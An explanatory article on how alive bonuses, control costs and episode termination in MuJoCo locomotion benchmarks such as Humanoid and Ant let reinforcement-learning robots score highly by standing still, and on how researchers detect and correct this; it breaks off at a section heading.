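# Idle and survival exploits in simulated locomotion benchmarks, and how to check a reward for them

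## How a locomotion benchmark scores a simulated robot

Humanoid is a simulated robot with a torso, two arms and two legs. Researchers use it to test programs that learn to control movement. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, the goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. However, a program that has learned only to stand can still score well. If the robot makes small corrections to keep its balance and stays upright in place until the trial ends, the benchmark gives it about 5,000 points, as Mania, Guy and Recht pointed out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018).

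Many locomotion benchmarks give a simulated robot a fixed reward for every time step it stays upright, separate from any reward for moving. These rewards add up over a trial, so a robot can raise its score by standing still even when the benchmark is working as designed.

### Steps, episodes and returns

These benchmarks are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The simulation advances in short steps. At each step, the program receives a description of the robot's state, chooses an action, and gets a single number as its reward. In Humanoid, the description is a list of 348 numbers (including joint angles, velocities and forces), the action is a set of 17 joint torques, and each step lasts 0.015 seconds.

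A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, though Mania and colleagues got high scores from a linear formula. A stochastic policy draws its action at random from a range of likely ones, while a deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. An episode is one run of the simulation, from the starting pose until the robot fails or reaches the time limit. Humanoid's limit is 1,000 steps by default, or 15 seconds of simulated time. Most benchmarks report the return, which is the sum of the rewards a policy collects in one episode.

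Learning algorithms usually try to maximize a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats consequences more than roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps away as negligible. Steps in that paper last 0.01 seconds, so with γ at 0.99 this limit is about one second, whereas the return covers the whole episode. Some papers, including *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), use "return" to mean the discounted sum.

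The best-known tasks run on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. They first appeared in 2016 in Gym, OpenAI's library of test tasks, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. The foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks. Six involve locomotion: HalfCheetah (a runner confined to two dimensions), Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs, also in two dimensions), Swimmer, Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. In the other five, the program balances poles, moves an arm or gets a humanoid to stand up. When it announced version 5, the foundation said that "hundreds if not thousands" of academic papers had used these tasks, but acknowledged that the robot models date from about 2012 and are not realistic. Researchers still use the tasks, and *LPPG-RL* (2025), a paper on learning several objectives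 in order of priority, calls Humanoid a standard benchmark.

### What each term of the reward is for

The fullest version of the reward in these tasks has four parts:

reward per step = alive bonus + (speed weight × forward speed) − control cost − contact cost

The alive bonus, also called the survival bonus or healthy reward in papers and code, is a constant that the robot collects on every step if it has not fallen. The speed term represents the task itself and turns negative if the robot moves backwards. The control cost is a weight times the sum of the squared actions. It discourages violent, wasteful movement, and the squaring penalizes one large torque more than several small ones with the same total. The contact cost penalizes external forces on the body in the same way, so a robot that slams its feet into the ground loses points. Humanoid caps the contact cost to prevent a single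 hard impact from outweighing the other terms.

Not every task has all four parts. Mania and colleagues list Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid as the Gym tasks with an alive bonus. Other simulators add parts. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) prints humanoid reward code for the Isaac Gym simulator that includes an alive reward and an action penalty. The code also has rewards for facing the right way and keeping the torso upright, has penalties for using electricity and pushing joints to their limits, and adjusts the reward of robots that have fallen.

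*LPPG-RL* spells out the order of importance behind the Humanoid terms: the robot must first learn to survive, then to move forward, and last to save energy. A sum does not enforce that order. It makes the points interchangeable, so that a point from standing is worth exactly as much as a point from running, and whether the learner bothers to run depends on the weights. (The DeepMind Control Suite and *HumanoidBench* (2024) avoid the exchange by multiplying standing by moving, with no alive bonus.)

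### Falling and running out of time

An episode can end by termination or truncation, and the difference strongly affects what a robot learns from the reward. Termination means the robot has failed. In Humanoid, this happens when the torso's height leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. Truncation is Gymnasium's term for ending an episode at the time limit, when the robot could have continued.

Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward still to come from there. After a termination no more reward follows, so the algorithm should count only the last reward. At a time limit the robot is still standing and would have earned more, so the algorithm should add to the last reward γ times the estimated value of the state the robot reached. Pardo and colleagues argue that treating a time limit as a termination is a common mistake in tasks with no natural time limit.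 With the correct treatment, a Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, got significant improvements from the same correction with a different algorithm, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

Termination therefore affects the robot's return even though the reward formula has no term for it. A steady reward of r per step, continued indefinitely, has a discounted value of r/(1 − γ), or 100r when γ is 0.99. A fall that ends the episode removes that value, which lowers the return if r is positive and raises it if r is negative, as happens when the penalties exceed the positive reward terms.

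A fall forfeits less future reward as the time limit approaches, and none at the very end. When Pardo and colleagues gave a Hopper agent the remaining time as an extra input, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself ahead at the last moment, which they call a "photo finish". This strategy makes sense if the task lasts a fixed time, but it is useless if the designer wanted a robot that keeps going.

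### Where the alive bonus came from

Two papers from 2015 show the bonus in an early form. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the learning algorithm of that name, gave its Hopper +1 for each step on which it had not fallen. Schulman and colleagues then used the algorithm on three-dimensional robots, with these rewards:

| Task | Main term | Weight on squared torques | Weight on squared impact forces | Constant per step | Fall height (centre of mass) |
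|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped locomotion | forward velocity | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | +0.2 | 0.8 m |
| Quadruped locomotion | forward velocity | 0.000001 | 0.001 | +0.05 | 0.2 m |
| Biped getting up | minus the squared distance of the head from a height of 1.5 m | 0.00001 | none | none | none |

They say the constant encourages longer episodes, because the squared penalties might otherwise lead to a policy that ends the episode as quickly as possible. So the constant bonus began, at least here, as a guard against policies that fall on purpose. The third row fits this reading. The getting-up task gives a negative reward on every step and has no bonus, but it also has no fall rule that would let the robot escape the penalties by ending the episode.

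The bonuses are small compared with the speed term. With a speed weight of 1, a bonus of 0.2 is worth as much as moving at 0.2 metres per second. Ignoring penalties, a biped that stands for the full 2,000 steps collects 400 points, and one that runs at 1 metre per second for the same time collects 2,400. But the runner earns 1.2 points a step, so it has to stay up for 334 steps, a sixth of the episode, to overtake the biped that stands still. A quadruped running at the same speed, with a bonus of 0.05, needs only 96 steps to overtake one that stands still.

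Later versions gave a larger alive bonus. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the Humanoid running rewards of three simulators. The alive bonus is 5 in the MuJoCo version and 2 in both Roboschool (a free alternative to the MuJoCo tasks) and the paper's own simulator. The speed weight is 1 in Roboschool and the paper's simulator. By the same arithmetic, a robot that runs at 1 metre per second in either of these must survive two thirds of the episode before it outscores one that stands.

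One reason to include the bonus, even though it makes standing still attractive, is that early policies fall almost at once. A robot that topples within a few steps has covered hardly any distance, so the speed term gives the learner little signal, while the bonus rewards each extra step it stays upright. Reda and colleagues tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker in the PyBullet simulator, with ten training runs for each. To keep the comparison fair, they scored every policy without the bonus. The default of 1 did clearly best. With no bonus, the learner struggled to find a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it produced a walker that balances and never takes a step. The test covered one robot and one algorithm, so the values themselves will not carry over to other tasks, though the pattern probably will.

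The other reason for the bonus is random exploration. A learner that explores by adding noise to its actions keeps knocking its own robot over, even when the underlying policy is sound. Mania and colleagues guess that the Gym designers "probably" added the bonus to help such stochastic policies. Their own method instead varies the parameters of a deterministic policy and compares the resulting returns. The bonus hurt this method because it discouraged policies that fall early, which the search has to pass through on the way to a gait, and the robots ended up standing still for a thousand steps. They subtracted the bonus during training and put it back for evaluation.

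This result fits the guess, and so does the experiment on the two-legged walker, where training without a bonus failed. The two seem to conflict, but the algorithm in the walker experiment explores by adding noise to its actions. They come from different simulators, so they are not a controlled comparison.

### Three ways for the balance to go wrong

If the survival bonus is large compared with what the robot can earn by moving, the learner settles on an idle policy that keeps the robot within the permitted posture and makes no progress. If the bonus is too small, the robot lunges forward and falls, because the dive earns a speed reward and falling forfeits little future reward. If the penalties outweigh the other terms, making the reward per step negative, the learner gains by ending the episode early.

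The first two appeared early. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) reports that, before a robot can move far without falling, learners can get stuck "staying at the origin or diving forward slowly". Factors outside the reward can also make idling easier. Reda and colleagues found that when the policy sets target angles for the joints and a low-level controller supplies the torques, the policy can hold a standing pose with one constant output. Learning then got stuck more often, and the problem was worst on the two-legged walker.

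Standing still is the most troublesome of the three for anyone reading results, because it can earn a high return. Ignoring penalties, the 2015 biped can earn a return of 400 by standing for 20 seconds, by running at 1 metre per second for 3.3 seconds before falling, or by sprinting at 3 metres per second for 1.25 seconds before falling. Readers therefore can't identify a survival exploit, meaning any behaviour that earns its score mainly by prolonging the episode, from the return alone.

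A learner's score is more useful when compared with the idle score, the return of an idle policy over a full episode. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* includes an idle score in a note to its learning curves, which says that the hopper and the walker can score −1 by standing balanced, with no forward velocity. (The minus sign makes sense if the curves plot cost, the negative of reward, per step.) Later papers have often left out the idle score. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) addresses a related doubt about whether a learner with a good score on Gym's Hopper can make the robot hop at all, and tests four algorithms first published with Gym's version on another suite's Hopper.

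A benchmark can also score each achievement separately instead of adding them together. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) evaluates controllers for a real humanoid separately on how well they withstand disturbances, how accurately they follow commands and how much energy they use. Similar measures can be built in Gymnasium, where Humanoid returns each reward term separately at every step, along with the robot's position.

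## The Humanoid task, where standing still earns about 5,000 points

In Humanoid-v5, the current version of the task, the reward for each step is:

reward = 5 + (1.25 × forward speed) − (0.1 × sum of the squared torques) − contact cost

The 5 is the alive bonus, the speed is in metres per second, and the contact cost is 0.0000005 times the sum of the squared external forces on the body, capped at 10 points a step. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists these as the default settings, and researchers can change any of them when they load the task.

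A robot that stands for all 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. Each of the 17 torques is limited to between −0.4 and 0.4, so the control cost cannot exceed 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.272 points a step, or 272 points over the whole episode. The idle score before contact costs must therefore lie between 4,728 and 5,000. Contact costs matter mainly in hard impacts. A single force of 1,000 newtons subtracts half a point, and a force of about 3,160 newtons cancels the bonus for one step.

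Movement earns much less. The robot has to run at 4 metres per second, fast enough to finish a marathon in under three hours, before its speed earns as much as its upright posture. A time step lasts 0.015 seconds, so each metre forward earns 1.25 / 0.015 = 83.3 points at any speed. The bonus for staying upright therefore equals the reward for travelling 6 centimetres per time step, or 60 metres over a full episode.

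The risk of falling, rather than the control cost, keeps the robot still. Walking at 0.22 metres per second earns enough to offset the largest possible control cost, so a robot that never fell would do better to walk at any ordinary pace. But a fall ends the episode, and the robot loses whatever bonus it had not yet collected. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the robot got the bonus on all of them, the bonus would add 5,000 points to every policy's return and make no difference to which policy was best.

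### How often a walking robot can afford to fall

A short calculation shows when walking is worth the risk. Compare a robot that stands still and never falls with one that walks and has the same chance p of falling at every step. Both get the bonus b. The walker also makes a net gain d, which is its speed reward minus any extra costs of moving. With a discount factor γ and no time limit, standing is worth

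b / (1 − γ)

The walker earns b + d on the current step. With probability 1 − p it is still upright afterwards and faces the same prospects again, so its value V satisfies

V = (b + d) + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = (b + d) / (1 − γ + γp)

Walking is worth more than standing when (b + d)(1 − γ) > b(1 − γ + γp). The terms in b(1 − γ) cancel, which leaves

p < (1 − γ)d / (γb)

On Humanoid, b is 5, and d is 1.25 at 1 metre per second if moving adds no penalties. With γ at 0.99, walking earns more than standing only if p is below about 0.0025, which is one fall in roughly 400 steps, or one every six seconds. If walking incurred the largest possible control cost and standing incurred none, the limit would be one fall in about 500 steps.

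Published returns are not discounted, and without discounting the walker needs to last longer. At 1 metre per second it earns 6.25 points a step, so it has to stay up for 800 of the 1,000 steps to match the 5,000 points of a robot that stands still. The table gives both figures for several speeds, ignoring costs.

| Forward speed | Reward per step | Average steps before a fall at which walking breaks even, γ = 0.99 | Steps needed to reach 5,000 points |
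|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 5.625 | 792 (11.9 s) | 889 (13.3 s) |
| 1 m/s | 6.25 | 396 (5.9 s) | 800 (12 s) |
| 2 m/s | 7.5 | 198 (3 s) | 667 (10 s) |
| 4 m/s | 10 | 99 (1.5 s) | 500 (7.5 s) |

The gap between the last two columns means that a learner can raise its discounted value while lowering its average return, which is the published score. For example, a robot that walks at 1 metre per second and falls on average once in 1,000 steps has a discounted value of about 569 with γ at 0.99, against 500 for standing, so walking is better by that measure. But many of its episodes end early, and its average return is only about 3,950, roughly a thousand points less than it would get by standing. A score below 5,000 therefore does not prove that a robot cannot walk. To average 5,000 at this speed, the robot would have to complete about 63% of its episodes without a fall.

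The formula also shows how γ and the bonus affect the trap. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.995, the walker must fall half as often, about once in 800 steps, to match standing still, because a learner that looks further ahead has more bonus to lose. With a smaller bonus, the walker can fall more often. The 2015 biped had a bonus of 0.2 and a speed weight of 1, so with γ at 0.99 it could fall once every 20 steps at 1 metre per second and still do better than if it stood still.

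These comparisons are between finished policies, but a learner does not begin with one. A robot that has just learned to lurch forward might move at 1 metre per second and fall after one second, earning about 420 points, less than a tenth of what it would get for standing. Learning algorithms mostly improve a policy by small changes, and the policies between steady standing and steady walking can easily score worse than either. When they do, standing is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a much better policy exists.

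### A random search that stood still for a thousand steps

Mania and colleagues ran into this local optimum with a very simple method. Their policy is a matrix that multiplies the robot's state to produce torques. The search starts with every entry at zero. In each round, it generates a set of random changes to the matrix and runs one episode with each change added and another with it subtracted. It then moves the matrix towards the versions with higher returns.

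This search uses only the total return of each episode, so the bonus can easily outweigh the speed reward. If one version of the robot stays up 100 steps longer than another, it gets 500 extra points, and the other would have to travel 6 metres further to make up the difference. Early in training, when no version can travel 6 metres, the search favours whatever keeps the robot upright. Mania and colleagues describe the standing policies it found as likely local optima.

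Late in training on Humanoid, small changes to a high-scoring policy could make the robot fall early, so the returns within one round varied widely. The search therefore divides each update by the spread of the returns. Without that correction, its steps by round 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training. With b at zero, standing still earns slightly less than zero because of the control cost, so any forward movement whose speed reward covers its control cost scores higher. The robot still has a reason to stay upright, since it can collect speed reward only while the episode lasts, but falling while trying a new movement no longer loses it 5 points for each remaining step.

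Their best Humanoid policy averaged 11,600 points over 100 episodes with the standard reward, higher than any result they had found in the literature. They also repeated the training with 100 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run), and some robots learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. The speed reward counts displacement along one axis and ignores which way the robot faces, so all of these gaits can earn it. Removing the bonus got the robots moving but did not make them walk like people.

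The experiment has a weakness as a comparison of methods because Mania and colleagues trained their own search on an altered reward but took the figures for rival algorithms from other papers. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the success came from the search and how much from removing the bonus. The results do show that the standard reward was enough to make this search settle on standing still.

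### Thresholds that a standing robot can pass

Researchers often measure how quickly a method learns by counting the episodes it needs to reach a set score. Mania and colleagues report that for Humanoid, Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 2,500 and Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280. Mania and colleagues rejected both because they did not consider these scores meaningful for locomotion with the bonus in place.

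A score of 2,500 is a poor threshold because a robot can reach it by standing for 7.5 seconds, half of a full episode, and then falling over. A method that reaches it in few episodes may only have learned quickly how to balance.

The threshold of 5,280 lies above the idle score, so reaching it requires some movement. Mania and colleagues point out that a robot can pass 5,000 by standing until the last moment and then falling forward. The torso starts at a height of 1.4 metres, and the episode ends when it drops below 1.0. If the body tips over its feet like a plank, the torso travels just under a metre forward, which is worth about 80 points and would bring the total to about 5,080. To reach 5,280, the robot has to travel about 3.4 metres in total, which it can do at a shuffle of 0.22 metres per second over 15 seconds.

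Mania and colleagues instead used a threshold of 6,000, which Salimans and colleagues had already used for evolution strategies, another method that searches by making random changes to a policy. The search by Mania and colleagues needed an average of 142,600 episodes to reach it. Changing the threshold left their comparison with other methods incomplete. They had to estimate from published learning curves that a natural gradient method needed about 130,000 episodes, and they had no figure for Trust Region Policy Optimization.

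### Working out distance and speed from a return

If the robot completes the episode, its return converts directly into an average speed. The bonus contributes 5,000 points and each metre per second contributes 1.25 × 1,000 = 1,250 points, so, ignoring costs:

speed = (return − 5,000) / 1,250

| Return over a full episode | Average speed | Distance in 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 m/s | 0 m |
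| 5,280 | 0.22 m/s | 3.4 m |
| 6,000 | 0.8 m/s | 12 m |
| 7,500 | 2 m/s | 30 m |
| 10,000 | 4 m/s | 60 m |
| 11,500 | 5.2 m/s | 78 m |

Because of the control cost, the true speed is higher than the table shows, by at most 0.22 metres per second. Correcting for this hardly changes the speed at 11,500 points but could double it at 5,280. The older scores come from version 1 of the task, and the foundation's version history lists no change in the speed weight since then. According to the same history, the robot model changed slightly in a later release of Gym, and results from before and after that change are not comparable. The conversion therefore gives an idea of what an old score meant, but it can't be used to rank old scores against new ones.

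Subtracting the idle score changes how large the differences between methods look. A policy with a return of 11,600 scores less than twice as much as one with 6,000, but it moves more than six times as fast, at 5.3 metres per second against 0.8. A rise from 6,000 to 7,000 increases the return by a sixth but doubles the speed.

Policies that sometimes fall need a more general formula:

return = (5 × steps survived) + (83.3 × metres travelled) − costs

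Since no episode lasts longer than 1,000 steps, the bonus contributes at most 5,000 points, and any points above that must come from distance. A robot that scores 6,000 has therefore travelled at least 12 metres, whether or not it fell. It may have gone further. For example, a robot that runs at 4 metres per second for 9 seconds and then falls also scores 6,000, after covering 36 metres. Because the formula is linear, an average return of 6,000 likewise means an average distance of at least 12 metres.

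A return below 5,000 carries no such guarantee. A return of 4,000 could come from a robot that stood for 12 seconds (800 steps) and toppled, or from one that ran 24 metres in 6 seconds (400 steps) before it fell. Reporting the average episode length next to the average return would distinguish the two, and the formula would then give the distance. This requires no extra measurement, because every training program already has to count the steps.

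### Changing the size of the bonus

An experiment by Reda and colleagues on PyBullet's two-legged walker directly tests this trade-off. It used the TD3 algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99.

The break-even calculation helps to explain why the robots fell forward with no bonus and only balanced on the spot with a bonus of 5. Take three behaviours. One robot stands and never falls. Another throws itself forward at 1 metre per second and hits the ground after half a second, or 30 steps at the walker's 60 steps per second. The third walks at 1 metre per second, unsteadily, and falls once in 200 steps on average. If a speed of 1 metre per second earns 1 point a step, as in Roboschool, and penalties are negligible, their discounted values are:

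| Bonus | Standing | Diving forward | Walking unsteadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 52 | 134 |
| 5 | 500 | 156 | 401 |

With no bonus, walking still earns more than diving or standing, but the robot cannot walk early in training. It can dive forward, which earns some reward, or stand still, which earns none. It has to learn to stay on its feet before it can walk, but it gets no reward for that until it can also move, so it keeps falling forward.

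With a bonus of 1, standing is worth more than diving, which gives the learner a reason to master balance first. Walking is worth more than standing, even for a robot that falls about every three seconds. The values therefore rise in the order in which the robot can learn the skills.

A bonus of 5 also gets the robot to balance, but then gives it no reason to start walking. At 1 metre per second, it would have to stay up for an average of 495 steps, or more than eight seconds, for walking to be worth the risk. With a bonus of 1, it would need 99 steps, which a robot just learning to walk is far more likely to manage. The example shows why the best bonus lies somewhere in the middle, but its speeds and falling rates are invented, so it doesn't show that 1 is best for any particular walker.

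Reda and colleagues tested all the policies without the bonus, which was necessary for a fair comparison. If each policy had kept its own bonus, a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps with the largest bonus would have scored 5,000, while a robot that walked steadily at 1 metre per second with a bonus of 1 would have scored 2,000.

They also kept the walker with target joint angles from getting stuck standing still, without changing the reward. They first trained it from a much wider range of starting poses for 180,000 interactions with the simulator, then moved it to the standard task once it had a basic gait. This probably worked because a pose that balances from one starting position will not balance from all of them, so the robot had to learn to move its legs.

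### Training without any bonus

Other researchers have copied Mania and colleagues' approach with less success. In *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks with evolution strategies. They found the same standing policies on Humanoid-v2 and also subtracted 5 points from every step in training. Their new method trains on episodes of 250, 500 and 750 steps alongside the full 1,000, and transfers learning from the short episodes to the long ones.

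The reported Humanoid scores exclude the bonus. After 40 million simulation steps, the new method averaged 345 points over 20 trials and ordinary evolution strategies averaged 137. At 83.3 points a metre, ignoring penalties, the robots covered about 4.1 and 1.6 metres, which doesn't suggest sustained walking. If a robot covered 4.1 metres and fell after 200 steps, the standard reward would give it 1,345 points, far below the roughly 5,000 for standing still.

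A third method that Zhang and colleagues tested confirms that, without the bonus, the robots fell over instead of standing still. The method limits episodes to 250 steps in the first quarter of training, 500 in the second and 750 in the third. It gave results identical to those of ordinary evolution strategies because no robot stayed up long enough to reach the limits.

The training may have been too short. Forty million steps are enough for 40,000 full episodes, while Mania and colleagues needed 142,600 episodes to reach their threshold. The comparison is rough, because robots that fall early get through many more episodes in the same number of steps, and because the two groups used different kinds of policy. Still, removing the bonus has not solved the problem if the robot can't walk after 40 million steps, and the gap between 345 and 137 shows how much the result depended on the rest of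 the training.

### Whether noisy learners need the bonus

One could argue that Mania and colleagues used the standard reward with the wrong kind of learner, since its survival bonus may be there to help algorithms that explore with noisy actions.

The break-even calculation gives this reply some support. It assumed that a robot standing still never falls, which is plausible for a deterministic policy that has learned to balance. With noisy actions, even a standing robot falls now and then. If its chance of falling at each step is q, walking is worth more than standing when

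p < q(1 + d/b) + (1 − γ)d / (γb)

Suppose the noise knocks over a standing Humanoid once in 200 steps. A robot walking at 1 metre per second can then fall as often as once in about 114 steps and still earn more than one standing still. If standing were perfectly safe, the walking robot could fall only once in 400 steps. The bonus therefore gives a noisy learner less reason to stand still.

Noise is a good reason to have some bonus, but it does not justify a large one. When the noise is strong, the first term dominates, and by that term a walker moving at 1 metre per second earns more than the stander only if it falls less than 25% more often. A gait learned early in training is unlikely to be that stable. The TD3 experiment is consistent with this, since the algorithm explores with noisy actions and still learned to balance on the spot when the bonus was 5.

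An alive bonus isn't the only way to help such a learner get started. *Hyper* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested TD3 on versions of Hopper and Walker2d that had no alive bonus and gave the robot one point only when its forward speed passed a threshold. Plain TD3 earned no points in any trial. With an added "curiosity" reward for unfamiliar situations, the same algorithm learned both tasks. We can't tell how much of the failure came from removing the bonus, because the threshold also meant that a slow robot got no credit for its speed. But the success with curiosity shows that a learner can do without a reward for staying upright if something else encourages it to explore.

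The argument about noise concerns training, so it doesn't justify counting the bonus in the published score. A researcher whose algorithm needs the bonus can train with it and then subtract 5 points for every step survived before reporting the result. A Humanoid that stands still for the whole episode would then score slightly below zero, and the best policy of Mania and colleagues would keep at least 6,600 of its 11,600 points.

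The corrected score measures distance minus costs, so a robot that sprints 12 metres in three seconds and crashes scores about the same as one that walks 12 metres in 15 seconds and stays on its feet. Here too, telling them apart requires the average episode length.

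## Ant and HalfCheetah, where control costs make doing nothing pay

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the control cost itself discourages movement. A learner starts with random movements, whose control cost exceeds the reward they bring, so the easiest way to raise its score is to move less. On Humanoid, the control cost hardly matters, and the robot stays still because of the alive bonus and the risk of falling.

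The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation and the Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation give these default rewards per step:

HalfCheetah: forward speed − (0.1 × sum of six squared actions)

Ant: 1 + forward speed − (0.5 × sum of eight squared actions) − contact cost

In both tasks, each action is a torque between −1 and 1, and an episode has up to 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. Each metre forward therefore earns 1 / 0.05 = 20 points. HalfCheetah has no alive bonus and never terminates, so a cheetah lying on its back can stay there until the time limit. Ant gives an alive bonus of 1 per step as long as the torso's height stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres.

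### What random movement costs

If an action is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, its square averages 1/3. A cheetah that moves at random therefore loses 0.1 × 6 × 1/3 = 0.2 points a step to the control penalty, or 200 over a 1,000-step episode. A cheetah that applies no torque avoids this penalty and scores about zero.

Published scores for random policies are lower still. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists −289.4, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists −280.2. If those policies chose their actions uniformly at random, the control cost accounts for about 200 of the lost points, and the other 80 to 90 would come from drifting about 4 metres backwards.

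A learner can gain most of those points without learning to run. *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark for learning from recorded data, includes recordings of a random policy on HalfCheetah. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, scored −17.9 on them. A policy trained to copy random actions tends to output their average, which is close to zero, so the cloned policy probably scored higher than the random one because it barely moved.

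An ant moving at random loses 0.5 × 8 × 1/3 = 1.33 points a step to the control cost, more than the survival bonus of 1. Over a full episode it would lose a net 333 points, while an ant that did nothing would gain about 1,000. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reports a random score of −70.3 for Ant-v4. An ant losing a third of a point per step reaches that score after about 210 steps, so random movement probably takes the torso outside the permitted heights after about ten seconds. Ending early raises the ant's score, since it would have lost another 263 points over the remaining steps.

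The idle score of 1,000 is calculated because the foundation's documentation gives no measured value. The calculation assumes that an ant with slack motors stays within the height limits, which is plausible because the torso starts at 0.75 metres and has to sink below 0.2 metres to end the episode. The limits don't depend on which way up the ant is, so an upside-down ant can still collect the bonus.

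Contact costs barely change the figure. The simulator clips each of 78 force readings to between −1 and 1 and multiplies the sum of their squares by 0.0005, so the cost can't exceed 0.039 points a step, or 39 an episode. (Some older versions recorded these forces as zero.) An ant that stays healthy without moving therefore scores between 961 and 1,000, plus or minus 20 points for each metre it slides while settling.

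### How the learner discovers that smaller actions pay

If a learner explores by adding noise with standard deviation σ to a mean action, the expected control cost on Ant is

0.5 × (sum of the eight squared means + 8σ²)

With the means at zero, noise of 0.5 subtracts 1 point a step, which cancels the bonus. Noise of 0.25 subtracts only 0.25 points a step, so halving the noise gains 750 points over a full episode.

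Using smaller torques is easy to learn because it increases the reward on the same step, whatever position the robot is in. Moving forward is much harder to learn because several joints have to push in the right order. The learner therefore tends to reduce its torques before it finds a gait, and with less exploration noise, it is less likely to find one by chance later.

The table shows how much more severe this is on Ant than on HalfCheetah. Action size is the root mean square of the actions. Both tasks give 1 point per step for each metre per second of forward speed, so the control cost per step is also the speed, in metres per second, that a robot needs to score as much as a motionless one.

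| Size of the actions | HalfCheetah, cost per step | Ant, cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.58 (uniformly random) | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| 1 (always at the limit) | 0.6 | 4 |

A cheetah using all its strength only has to move forward faster than 0.6 metres per second to earn more than it would by standing still. An ant using half its strength has to exceed 1 metre per second. The ant can also lose its survival bonus by leaving the height limits, so the same break-even condition applies as on Humanoid.

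Standing still is a local optimum when small torques only flex a leg without producing a step. Until the torques are large enough to carry the robot forward, each increase lowers the reward. If speed rose in proportion to torque, the learner could start with very small movements and work up, because the control penalty grows with the square of the torque and a small enough movement would always earn more reward than it lost.

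*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) shows the effect of control costs most clearly on a pendulum that the learner has to swing upright. The learner earns nothing until the pendulum is nearly upright, so under an action penalty a small push loses points and gains none. With no penalty, all three methods in the experiment solved the task. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the standard method, which plans for the best average outcome, succeeded only some of the time. At 0.2, only the paper's own method succeeded. It plans as if the most favourable plausible outcome will happen, which makes a penalised attempt look worthwhile.

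They also varied the penalty on HalfCheetah, where larger penalties left the other methods stuck with poor scores. But their method did better even without a penalty, so the control cost accounts for only part of the gap.

A penalty seems to cause this collapse only if the learner can wait somewhere without being penalized. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) offers evidence from outside locomotion. A navigation task called MysteryPath deducted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. The best possible policy never incurs this penalty, but every network in the experiment ended with a success rate of zero, wandering among known safe squares until time ran out. The same penalty caused no collapse on a second task that had no penalty-free place to wait. On MysteryPath, a reward for novelty restored two of the networks to their earlier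 success rates, even when it averaged only 0.3 times the penalty.

### Ants that stopped moving

*Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the exploit in an ant simulated in Isaac Gym. The ant had to pass through a gate, and its reward included the usual constant of 1 for survival. When trained directly on the final task, the ant tended not to move, which the paper attributes to the action penalties.

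Another case involves both the penalty and the bonus. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022) describes a method that adjusts an ant's body while it learns to walk. On a slope, seven of eight training runs got stuck with the ant balancing in place. The method then made the problem worse by favouring large bodies, which could balance with little energy but were harder to walk with. When the bonus for staying upright was halved during training, none of the eight runs got stuck, and all of them beat the rival methods when scored with the original reward. Nothing else in the reward changed, so the bonus was at least part of the reason the ants had stayed in place.

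User reports are harder to interpret. In the GitHub discussion *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards*, a user describes robots that will not walk on flat ground. One reply suggests that the penalty for moving may be too high, and another asks about the collision settings. The discussion shows that people encounter this problem in practice, but it doesn't establish that the control cost caused it.

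The obvious remedy is to reduce the control cost. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with a weight of zero for a new robot and raising it as needed. Its example loads a four-legged robot into the Ant task with a weight of 0.001 instead of the default 0.5.

Subtracting the alive bonus would not be enough for Ant, though it got the humanoids of Mania and colleagues moving. It lowers the idle score from 1,000 to zero, but a randomly moving ant still earns 1.33 points a step less than a motionless one. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) sets the control cost, the contact cost and the bonus to zero, so that only forward progress counts. It also gives the ant time to recover from a fall, ending the episode only after a full second upside down.

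### Published Ant scores compared with doing nothing

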